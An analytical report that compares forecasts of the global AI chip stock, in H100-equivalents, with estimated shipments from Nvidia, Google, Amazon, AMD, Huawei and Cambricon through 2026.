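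Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips did. It projected that AI data centers in the United States would grow from about 3 gigawatts to 30 gigawatts by 2030, or 47% a year. With chips doing 28% more operations per watt each year, that would let computing grow about 1.9x a year, compared with 2.3x for chip production. The power estimate was deliberately cautious because it assumed that supply would not grow faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030.

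### Dean's forecast for AI 2027, April 2025

Dean projected the stock directly, year by year, as the product of better chips and more chips.

Chip efficiency here means computing power per unit of silicon area. Dean took a historical trend of 1.35x a year from Epoch AI and checked it against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected 16-bit speed to rise sixfold from the H100 to Rubin, with about 2.4 times the silicon area. Speed per area would therefore rise 2.5-fold in three years, or 1.36x a year.

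Chip production, measured in area, grows 1.65x a year. Dean went through the same three inputs as Epoch AI:

1. Wafers were plentiful. Accelerators used at most 3% of the output of TSMC's two most advanced process families in 2023. Even if production doubled every year, they would need no more than about 40% of the existing capacity by 2027.
2. Packaging capacity had reportedly grown 2.5x from 2023 to 2024, and TSMC planned 1.6x a year through 2026. Dean expected TSMC to beat its plan and reach 2x, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages are harder to make and more of them fail.
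3. HBM had the same history and got the same treatment: 2.5x growth in 2024, a projection of 1.6x from SK Hynix, and an assumed 2x divided by 1.2 for taller, more difficult stacks.

Two divided by 1.2 is 1.67, which Dean rounded to 1.65. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives about 2.25x a year for total computing power.

| Year | Computing power per area (H100 = 1) | Area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | Production (million H100e) | Stock at year's end (million H100e) | AI data-center spending | AI data-center power |
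|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (estimate) | 0.66 | 3 | 2 | 4 | $110 billion | 5 GW |
| 2024 (estimate) | 0.9 | 5.5 | 5 | 8.5 | $270 billion | 9 GW |
| 2025 | 1.22 | 9 | 11 | 18 | $400 billion | 15 GW |
| 2026 | 1.64 | 16 | 25 | 40 | $600 billion | 29 GW |
| 2027 | 2.4 | 25 | 60 | 100 | $1 trillion | 62 GW |

The rows for 2023 and 2024 are estimates of what had already happened. Dean estimated that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, of which 650,000 were actual H100s, and assumed that Nvidia had 60% of the market. For 2024, Dean estimated 3 million for Nvidia and 2 million for everyone else. The stock before 2023 was about another 2 million, and chips last about four years.

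Dean expected efficiency to grow slightly faster than its trend in 2027 because AI companies would have automated some chip design by then. After 2027, a shortage of wafers would slow the growth of chip production from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x. If efficiency kept to its trend, total computing power would then grow about 1.7x a year.

Dean's forecast that 11 million H100e would be produced in 2025 looks low compared with Dean's own estimates of purchases that year. Those estimates, based on the announced budgets of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, total 9.7 million H100e. In 2024 the same five companies bought about 3.25 million, or 65% of production. If their share stayed the same, 2025 production would have to be about 15 million. Production of 11 million would leave only 1.3 million for the rest of the world, including China and all the smaller cloud companies. Dean expected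 the largest buyers' share to grow, but a rise from 65% to 88% in one year is large. Dean based the production forecast on packaging and memory and did not use the budgets.

Dean also projected that the leading company's share of the stock in use would grow about 1.5x a year. Combined with 2.25x annual growth in the stock itself, this would increase the company's total computing 3.4x a year. Dean projected that the largest training run would use 10²⁷ operations at 16 bits if it ended in May 2025, and 2 × 10²⁸ if it ended in March 2027. The May 2025 figure is between Cotra's original figure for 2025 and the one implied by her revised price with the same $1 billion in spending.

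### Metaculus, September 2025

Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) opened on 1 September 2025. Its estimate is 64.8 million H100e, about a third below Dean's figure for nearly the same date. Only three people have contributed forecasts, so the estimate benefits little from averaging. Forecasters can also change their answers until the end of 2027, which means the estimate does not record what anyone expected in September 2025.

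The next table compares the three stock forecasts in millions of H100e. Epoch AI did not publish yearly figures, so its row shows the middle estimate for the start of 2024, multiplied by 2.3 each year after that.

| Forecast | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | 2.5 | 13 | 72 | 390 |
| Dean (2025) | 4 | 18 | 100 | – |
| Metaculus (2025) | – | – | 65 | – |

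The first row is very uncertain. Epoch AI's projected stock at the end of 2025 ranges from about 5 million chips, with every assumption at its low end, to about 29 million, with every assumption at its high end. Dean's figures are higher throughout, despite a slightly lower growth rate, only because Dean starts from a higher estimate of how many chips existed at the end of 2023.

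## Nvidia's shipments

Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, nearly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI tracked, according to *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026). The shipment figure is an estimate, because Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but has only occasionally said how many chips it sold.

### From revenue to chips

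Nvidia's data-center division sells accelerators and the switches and cables that connect them, and reports their revenue separately as compute and networking. Epoch AI starts from compute revenue, which has been 80% to 85% of the division's total in recent years, and subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services. It splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, such as one that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of compute revenue in early 2025. Then it divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

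The prices are uncertain because Nvidia doesn't publish a price list. In 2024, estimates for an H100 ranged from $20,000 to $40,000. Some of that spread comes from whether the price includes a share of the server, since a complete eight-GPU server sells for about 38% more than its GPUs. Epoch AI uses $27,000 to $35,000 for 2023, falling to $22,000 to $30,000 for 2025. Estimates for a rack of 72 B200s range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU, but part of that pays for networking or goes to other suppliers. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a B300.

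The quarter that ended on January 26, 2025 is a useful example because Nvidia gave a dollar figure for its newest chip, Blackwell. Blackwell revenue was $11 billion, about a third of the roughly $33 billion in total compute revenue. The H20, the weakened chip for China, brought in about 13% in that period, and the H100 and H200 account for the remaining $18 billion. The table removes 3% for software and cloud services before dividing by price.

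| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Chips at the middle price | Chips across the price range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | $11 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 290,000 | 250,000–320,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $18 billion | $25,000–32,000 | 620,000 | 550,000–700,000 |
| H20 | $4.3 billion | $10,000–15,000 | 340,000 | 280,000–420,000 |

Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that sales are constant within each fiscal quarter. About 71% of this quarter fell in 2024, which puts about 205,000 of the B200s in that year. Epoch AI's published figure is 201,000, with a 90% interval of 172,000 to 235,000 that mostly reflects uncertainty about the price. Assuming constant sales probably puts too many B200s in 2024, because production was still ramping up.

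B200s were 17% of the chips Nvidia shipped in the last calendar quarter of 2024 but provided 41% of the computing power. An error in the Blackwell price therefore matters far more than an equally large error in the H20 price. Price errors are likely to run in the same direction for several quarters, so adding up quarters reduces the uncertainty less than it would if the errors were independent.

### Huang's count of Hoppers and Blackwells

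In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The combined totals are within 3% of each other, but the model's Blackwell figure is about 15% lower than Huang's.

Rounding could explain the Hopper difference but not the Blackwell one. Huang's original Blackwell figure was 6 million, counting the two dies in each package separately. The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, which would round to 5 million.

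Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. This would explain only part of the shortfall of 460,000 Blackwells, because the model's extra 300,000 Hoppers represent about $8.5 billion, enough to buy about 220,000 Blackwells. An average Blackwell price 8% lower would explain the rest. That is plausible if Nvidia sold many standalone B200s or less powerful B100s, both of which cost less than the rack versions the model assumes.

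Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI's revenue split gives Hopper about $126 billion. At $25,000 each, that would be 5 million chips, a million more than Huang's figure. Matching his count requires a price closer to $30,000. Some of the difference may come from server parts and the L40, a cheaper data-center GPU whose sales Epoch AI's model leaves at zero.

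Huang's figure of 4 million for Hopper is not a fully independent test of Epoch AI's model, because Epoch AI used it to help set the model's prices. Epoch AI's *Changelog* describes a bug that had made the model use higher prices than intended for 2024 and 2025. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had been.

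The disagreement is small when measured in H100e. If every Blackwell is given the same 8-bit rating, Huang's counts convert to about 11.6 million H100e and the model's to 10.7 million. The true gap is even smaller if cheaper and slower variants explain the missing chips.

Mistaking the dies for packages would cause a much larger error. Counting each of the 6 million as 2.5 H100s would give 15 million H100e of Blackwells instead of 7.6 million. It would also suggest that Nvidia had shipped 50% more Blackwells than Hoppers (6 million against 4 million), when it had shipped 25% fewer packages. Counting dies makes sense for estimating how many wafers Nvidia used, provided that the computing power is also per die.

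### From the A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2026 is mostly calendar 2025. The table pairs each fiscal year with Epoch AI's estimate for the closest calendar year. The fourth-quarter figure in the 2025 estimate comes from a later version of the data.

| Fiscal year | Data-center revenue | Growth | Main chips | Shipments in the closest calendar year (million H100e) |
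|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.0 billion | – | A100 | 0.27 |
| 2024 | $47.5 billion | 3.2x | H100 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | $115.3 billion | 2.4x | H100, H200 | 3.3 |
| 2026 | $193.7 billion | 1.7x | B200, B300 | 8.9 |
| 2027, first three quarters | $271.8 billion | 2.1x | B300, first Rubins | – |

The growth factor in the last row is relative to the same three quarters of the year before. Revenue growth slowed for two years and then picked up. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, almost as much as in all of fiscal 2025.

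Each new Nvidia chip quickly brought in more revenue than the one before it. Nvidia began shipping the H100 by October 2022, and by January 2023 its revenue was "much higher" than the A100's. Blackwell went from a third of compute revenue to nearly 70% in one quarter, and the B300 made up two-thirds of Blackwell revenue within about two quarters of its release. As a result, the 3.6 million chips that Nvidia shipped in the first ten months of 2025 had twice the computing power of the 3.8 million it shipped in 2024.

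The 2023 press projections of 1.5 to 2 million H100s for 2024 were too low. Epoch AI estimates 2.7 million, including H200s, and even the low ends of its quarterly ranges add up to 2.3 million. Forecasters correctly expected shipments to triple. Most of their error came from underestimating 2023 shipments, which they put at 500,000 to 670,000 rather than about 890,000. Dean's later estimates of Nvidia's total shipments, 1.2 million H100e for 2023 and 3 million for 2024, are both within about 10% of Epoch AI's.

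The 2022 row covers only flagship AI chips, about 770,000 of them. The count of 2.64 million Nvidia data-center GPUs for that year presumably includes many cheaper models.

Rubin arrived roughly on the schedule Nvidia gave in May 2026, with a launch in the third quarter and volume production in the fourth (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*). In April 2026, TrendForce had raised its forecast of Blackwell's share of the year's high-end shipments from 61% to 71% (*Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments*). The first Rubin racks shipped in the quarter ending in October. Kerravala's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies got them into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell racks had needed.

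The same method gives a rough estimate for that quarter. If compute was again 80% to 85% of data-center revenue and every chip was a B300 at its 2025 price of about $43,000, Nvidia shipped 2.0 to 2.1 million GPUs, or 5.1 to 5.4 million H100e. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, this calculation gives 2.9 to 3.1 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's 2.96 million for the nearest calendar quarter. Mujtaba reported price rises on existing GPUs, and a 10% rise would cut the count by about 9%. If a tenth of the chips were Rubins, the H100e total would be about 25% higher in 8-bit terms, before allowing for Rubin's price.

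The shipment counts depend on Nvidia's revenue figures. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is investigating the company's accounting, according to *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette* (Estrada, 2026), though the focus is unclear and an investigation does not imply wrongdoing. Nvidia also delayed filing its full report for the October quarter. Part of the scrutiny concerns loans that Nvidia has backed so that AI startups could buy its chips. These loans make revenue a weaker measure of demand but do not necessarily affect the count, because chips bought with them still ship and add to the stock. Revenue booked in the wrong period, or for chips that never reached a customer, would affect the count directly.

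Customers other than hyperscalers make up a growing share of Nvidia's sales. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to everyone else, including smaller AI cloud companies, nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, while the same figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew about 70%.

### Guidance, analysts' expectations and orders

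Every quarter, Nvidia forecasts its total revenue for the next one. In May 2023 it forecast $11 billion when analysts expected about $7 billion. Actual revenue was $13.5 billion, nearly double the analysts' figure. No later quarter in the table below had a surprise that large.

| Forecast made | Quarter ended | Nvidia's forecast | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | July 2023 | $11.0 billion | $13.5 billion | +23% |
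| November 2023 | January 2024 | $20.0 billion | $22.1 billion | +11% |
| November 2024 | January 2025 | $37.5 billion | $39.3 billion | +5% |
| November 2025 | January 2026 | $65.0 billion | $68.1 billion | +5% |
| February 2026 | April 2026 | $78.0 billion | $81.6 billion | +5% |

The $65 billion forecast comes from Nvidia's release. The Machine Behind AI, an online reference work, gives the result and the forecast for the following quarter. Analysts now miss by similar amounts. According to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*, they expected revenue of $55.1 billion for the quarter ending in October 2025, and Nvidia took in $57.0 billion. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* that a year later they expected $109 billion and Nvidia took in $115.8 billion.

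Nvidia beats its forecasts by a steady 5% mostly because it forecasts cautiously. Its chips take months to make, so by the time it issues a forecast, it has already started producing nearly everything it will ship in the quarter. Forecasts can have small errors over three months and still have very large ones over two or three years.

Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter ending in January 2027, compared with the $125 billion that analysts expected. The forecast is 12% higher than revenue in the October quarter, but only about 4% higher per week. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) notes that the new quarter has an extra week.

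Nvidia's statements about orders are a better test because they cover a period further into the future. According to Hsiao's *Nvidia sees a US$500bn Blackwell–Rubin pipeline through 2026*, Nvidia said in November 2025 that it could see $500 billion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin through the end of 2026. Nvidia was counting from the start of 2025, so the figure included chips it had already delivered. Its data-center revenue from February to October 2025 was $131 billion, of which Hoppers and H20s made up roughly $20 billion at Epoch AI's prices. About $110 billion of the $500 billion had therefore already come in, leaving $390 billion for the next 14 months.

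By late October 2026, Nvidia had made another $334 billion from data centers, for a total of about $445 billion. At the October quarter's rate of $8.3 billion a week, the total would pass $500 billion before the middle of December, and Nvidia's guidance implies around $530 billion by the end of the year. Deliveries over those 14 months would be about 7% above the $500 billion in orders Nvidia had announced, assuming those orders covered networking as well as chips. If they covered chips alone, deliveries would fall more than 10% short.

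Nvidia later raised the figure to $1 trillion through 2027. With $530 billion delivered by the end of 2026, that would leave $470 billion for 2027, only about 9% more than four quarters like the last one. But Nvidia's management raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to about 75%, Kerravala reported, which implies total revenue of around $740 billion. The $1 trillion figure now looks nearly $200 billion too low. An order total includes only what customers have already committed to, so when customers keep ordering, it works better as a minimum than as a forecast.

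Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers also suggest how much it expects to sell, since it may have to pay for parts it can't sell. They rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia's costs are 25% to 30% of its revenue, so $390 billion of parts could support $1.3 to $1.6 trillion of sales. Some of those sales may come after 2027, since some of the supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala.

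### The China-only chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links to other chips. Both did arithmetic as fast as the originals, so an H800 counts as one H100e. New rules stopped their export to China in October 2023. Nvidia released the much slower H20 in February 2024 and sold it until the government restricted it in April 2025.

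Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 120,000 A800s, 120,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Its estimate of 960,000 H20s for 2024 is close to the 1 million that analysts gave Reuters. The three models make up 18% of the chips that Nvidia shipped from 2022 to October 2025 but only 3% of the computing power.

The 2023 ban had little visible effect on Nvidia's total shipments. Shipments of the A800 and H800 fell from 85,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to 29,000 in the fourth and zero in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same three quarters, H100 shipments rose from 260,000 to 420,000 to 550,000. H100s were reportedly scarce everywhere in 2023, and the H800 uses the same silicon, so Nvidia could probably sell to other customers what it could no longer sell to China.

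The H20 was harder to redirect because few buyers who could get an H100 wanted a chip with so little arithmetic speed. Hundreds of thousands of finished H20s went unsold. In the first quarter of 2025, just before the restriction, the H20 accounted for 30% of Nvidia's chips, about 14% of their sales value and 3% of their computing power. The loss was serious in units, but in H100e the growth of Blackwell made up for it many times over.

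Selling full-strength chips to China would have a larger effect. The H200 exceeds the export thresholds for computing performance almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A January 2026 rule nevertheless allowed exports of up to half the number sold in the United States. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg report that this could mean up to 1 million chips, which would have more than four times the computing power of all the H20s shipped combined. President Trump refused to allow the B30A, a Blackwell chip for China. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from AI chips for Chinese data centers.

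Sales that evade export controls make national totals unreliable but don't change the global total, because Nvidia records the revenue wherever the chips end up. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, is suspected of evading the controls, and Nvidia stopped listing Singapore among its revenue locations in mid-2025, Estrada notes. If much smuggling took place, estimates of China's share of the stock that count only the China-only models will be too low.

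## Chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

About a third of the AI computing power shipped in 2024 and 2025 came from chips that Nvidia did not design, most of them supplied by Google and Amazon. According to SemiAnalysis, Google started designing its own chips after realizing in 2013 that deploying AI at any scale would mean doubling its number of data centers.

Today the main attraction is avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, and Nvidia sells it for nearly six times as much. Google's TPU v7, also called Ironwood, costs about $5,000 to make, and Google pays about $12,000 for it. At that price, Google pays roughly $5,000 per H100e, compared with $6,000 for Amazon's Trainium2 and $17,000 for a B300. The TPU and Trainium figures exclude what Google and Amazon spend on their own engineers, but at these volumes the savings can cover a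 large engineering budget.

### Google

Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google doesn't publish volumes, but Broadcom publishes its AI chip revenue, which was $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. Broadcom's executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of this, or $8 to $8.5 billion, and the rest is networking. Meta, the other main customer that year, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU revenue was about $12 billion in 2025.

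To get a price, Epoch AI adds up the cost of the logic die, memory, packaging and other parts, then applies Broadcom's gross margin:

price to Google = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

The margin is probably around 60%, but could be anywhere from 50% to 65%. Raising it from 50% to 65% increases the price by 43% and cuts the number of chips by 30%.

The mix of models matters even more for computing power. A v5e costs Google about $2,700 and counts as 0.2 H100e, while its successor, the v6e, costs about $4,100 and counts as 0.93. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about margins and about how fast Google switches between models. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated computing power by 36%.

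The figures below through 2025 come from Epoch AI's January 2026 table, and those for 2026 come from Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

| Period | TPUs shipped | Million H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.0 million | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| January–September 2025 | 2.1 million | 1.86 | 0.90 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.78 million | 0.80 | 1.0 |
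| Second quarter of 2026 | about 0.5 million | about 1 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 0.8 million | 2 | 2.5 |

Google received about as many TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, so nearly all of the 2.5-fold growth came from more powerful chips. The count is also consistent with Broadcom's revenue. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that the company's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter. If custom accelerators were still 65% of that, they brought in about $10.9 billion, of which 800,000 TPUs at $12,000 each would account for $9.6 billion.

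Some projections for TPUs have been much too high. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives 4.3 million for 2026 and more than 35 million for 2028. It attributes both figures to Google, but the 2028 figure seems to come from the bank Mizuho. 龙玥 (Long Yue) writes in *博通大跌之际，这家投行放出“大卫星”* that the 2028 figure is more than twice Counterpoint Research's forecast for the custom chips of all the largest cloud companies combined. Even 4.3 million in 2026 looks unlikely. Broadcom shipped about 1.3 million in the second and third quarters together, so its shipments in the other two quarters and any shipments from Google's second supplier, MediaTek, would have to total 3 million.

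### TPUs for outside customers

Until 2026, Google was the only direct buyer of TPUs, and other companies could only rent them. In December 2025, Broadcom revealed that Anthropic had placed a $10 billion order for TPUs (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, and SemiAnalysis says it is buying about 400,000 and renting the other 600,000 from Google. This split affects who owns the chips but not the size of the world's stock.

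Direct sales make the chips harder to count. The Next Web values Anthropic's first 400,000 chips at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip, about twice the $12,000 Google pays for the chip alone. If Broadcom includes the whole rack in its chip revenue, dividing that revenue by $12,000 would roughly double the chip count. Alphabet, Google's parent company, began delivering TPU systems to customers' data centers in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*.

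Broadcom's other customers are growing too. It has started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, and Meta has ordered a gigawatt of chips for delivery from the second half of 2027. Google accounted for about 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2025, so estimates of its share could not be far off. The margin of error will widen as the other customers buy more.

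MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records an agreement to give Anthropic access to another five gigawatts of TPUs starting in 2027. If a data center draws twice the rated power of its chips, five gigawatts would run about 2.6 million chips that each draw as much power as a TPU v7.

### Amazon

Amazon's volumes are the least certain of the large makers' because no supplier's accounts offer a starting point like Broadcom's. Amazon does much of the design work in-house, and its outside design partners earn relatively little from it. Epoch AI therefore started from two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that they held about 714,000 and 320,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then scaled up:

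total Trainium2 = chips at the two campuses ÷ their share of Anthropic's Trainium2 ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2

If the first share is 70% to 85% and the second is 60% to 90%, the model gives 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The estimate published in January 2026 was higher, at 2.5 million, with a note in the table that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" that the total was above 2 million. The next month, Amazon reported 1.4 million. The formula gives that figure only if the two campuses hold 74% of all Trainium2 chips, which is close to the maximum that the assumed shares allow.

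The revised figures are still not quite consistent. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, and that the two campuses were running 750,000 by the middle of 2025. That would be every Trainium2 delivered by then, leaving none at Amazon's other sites or waiting for installation. Either the campuses filled up more slowly than estimated or the chips arrived earlier.

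Estimates of the number of Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia, range from 200,000 to 1 million for 2024. These chips are weak, so this amounts to only 40,000 to 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

### AMD

AMD sells its Instinct accelerators on the open market, so dividing revenue by price gives an estimate of the number sold, as it does for Nvidia. But AMD reports Instinct revenue together with sales of server CPUs. It did say that Instinct brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, and that revenue from its MI300 chips passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI interpolates the other quarters, and for 2025 it guesses Instinct's share of data-center revenue, using ranges between 25% and 53%.

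The result is 480,000 AMD chips in 2024, or 550,000 H100e. AMD earned about a twentieth of Nvidia's compute revenue that year but shipped a sixth as much computing power, because an MI300X has 1.3 times the rated speed of an H100 and sells for about half the price.

AMD's shipments, measured in H100e, fell by half between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. The United States had blocked exports of AMD's chip for China, and demand for the new MI325X was weak. The MI350 series brought shipments back to 0.2 million H100e in the third quarter. Oracle planned an initial deployment of 50,000 next-generation MI450s, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

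### Huawei and Cambricon

For Huawei, Epoch AI mostly combines other analysts' counts. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend chips and the research firm Bernstein projected 700,000, while the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI uses 800,000 chips for 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100e, up from 450,000 chips and 180,000 H100e in 2024.

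Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could equip with memory in 2026: 750,000 of the Ascend 950PR, which uses a slower kind of memory than HBM; 430,000 more 910Cs using stockpiled and smuggled HBM; and 320,000 of the 950DT, mostly using Chinese HBM. The total of 1.5 million matches the number Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

The number of Huawei chips nearly doubles, but their total computing power rises by only about two-thirds, to 0.88 million H100e, because the new chip is slower than the old one, at about 0.5 H100e compared with nearly 0.8 for the 910C. The new chip's logic dies are 40% smaller, probably because SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, gets too many defects on large dies.

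Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output, measured by total processing performance (TPP), at less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Measured in 8-bit H100e, the same Nvidia chips come to about 15 million, and Huawei's output is nearly 6% of that.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, is unusual in publishing its unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Excluding small embedded chips, Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of these were AI accelerators. At about 0.26 H100e each, they total about 29,000 H100e. Cambricon reportedly aims to sell 500,000 chips in 2026.

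Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, provides independent evidence of the country's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks its construction by satellite, using signs such as the blur of spinning cooling fans to tell when a building starts operating. The first AI building came online in June 2025 with about 19,000 H100e. Two more opened in May and August 2026, bringing the site to 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts. The images can't show the chips, so Epoch AI infers computing power from the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips available at the time.

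Huawei's Horinger data center has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. But the chips Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 would fill almost nine sites the size of Horinger, so if the shipment estimates are right, most of them are elsewhere.

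The AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). These chips would provide about as much computing power as Horinger and account for half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate China's share of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 at about 10%, including chips made in China.

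### Does Nvidia supply 60%?

The next table gives each maker's shipments in millions of H100e. It combines Epoch AI's January 2026 table with the revised figures for Amazon. Half of Amazon's deliveries in the second half of 2025 are assumed to have come by the end of September. Coverage of AMD, Amazon and the Chinese makers starts in 2024.

| Maker | 2023 | 2024 | Jan.–Sept. 2025 | Share, 2024 | Share, Jan.–Sept. 2025 |
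|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.10 | 3.32 | 5.97 | 65% | 65% |
| Google | 0.19 | 0.73 | 1.86 | 14% | 20% |
| Amazon | – | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6% | 6% |
| AMD | – | 0.55 | 0.47 | 11% | 5% |
| Huawei | – | 0.18 | 0.40 | 4% | 4% |
| Cambricon | – | 0.01 | 0.02 | under 1% | under 1% |

For AI 2027, Dean assumed that Nvidia supplied 60% of all computing power, which is roughly right for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI thinks that chips from makers it doesn't track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Intel, make up less than 10% of the global stock. If these makers supplied 10% of shipments, Nvidia's share would drop to 58%. Counting only chips above Dean's performance minimum would raise Nvidia's 2024 share to about 70%.

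The assumption also seems to hold in 2026. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter ending in October implies a little over 5 million H100e, compared with 2 million for Google's TPUs. If all other suppliers still made up 15% of the total, Nvidia's share was just over 60%. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* objected that the AI 2027 forecast "basically completely ignores China" when estimating chip production. At Huawei's current share, including China would change the total by only a few percent.

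For 2023, though, 60% looks too low for Nvidia's share. Dean's estimate of 1.2 million H100e for Nvidia would then imply another 0.8 million from everyone else, presumably mostly from Google, but Epoch AI's table lists only 0.19 million for Google. Switching to TPP doubles the weight of the TPU v4 but adds less than 0.03 million H100e, so the choice of unit explains almost none of the difference. Dean's performance minimum also excludes the v5e, which made up most of Google's computing power that year. Without it, Google has only about 0.06 million.

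Broadcom's revenue also makes a much higher figure for Google implausible. Google paid about $15,000 per H100e in 2023, so 0.6 million H100e would have cost about $9 billion. Broadcom's revenue from all its custom-chip customers was less than that in the following fiscal year.

The other makers probably can't account for the gap either. AMD didn't release its MI300X until December 2023, and Amazon's Trainium2 came a year later. Epoch AI says that the makers missing from its early data supplied less than 10% of production at the start of 2024. Its own table puts their share of H100e at about 25% for that quarter, partly because it spreads yearly totals evenly and so includes 125,000 Trainium2 chips months before their launch. But even if the missing makers supplied a fifth of the computing power in 2023, the total would be 1.6 million H100e, with Nvidia at 68%, and Dean's 2 million would still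 be about 25% too high.

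## The measured global stock against the forecasts

From the start of 2022 to the end of 2025, the five largest designers delivered about 20.5 million H100e, two-thirds of that in 2025. Dean had forecast a stock of 18 million for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's 2024 projection implied about 13 million.

### Adding up the makers

The rows of Epoch AI's January 2026 table add up to 0.28 million H100e for 2022, 1.3 million for 2023 and 5.3 million for 2024. Epoch AI later cut its Trainium2 estimate, which lowers the 2024 figure to 5.2 million.

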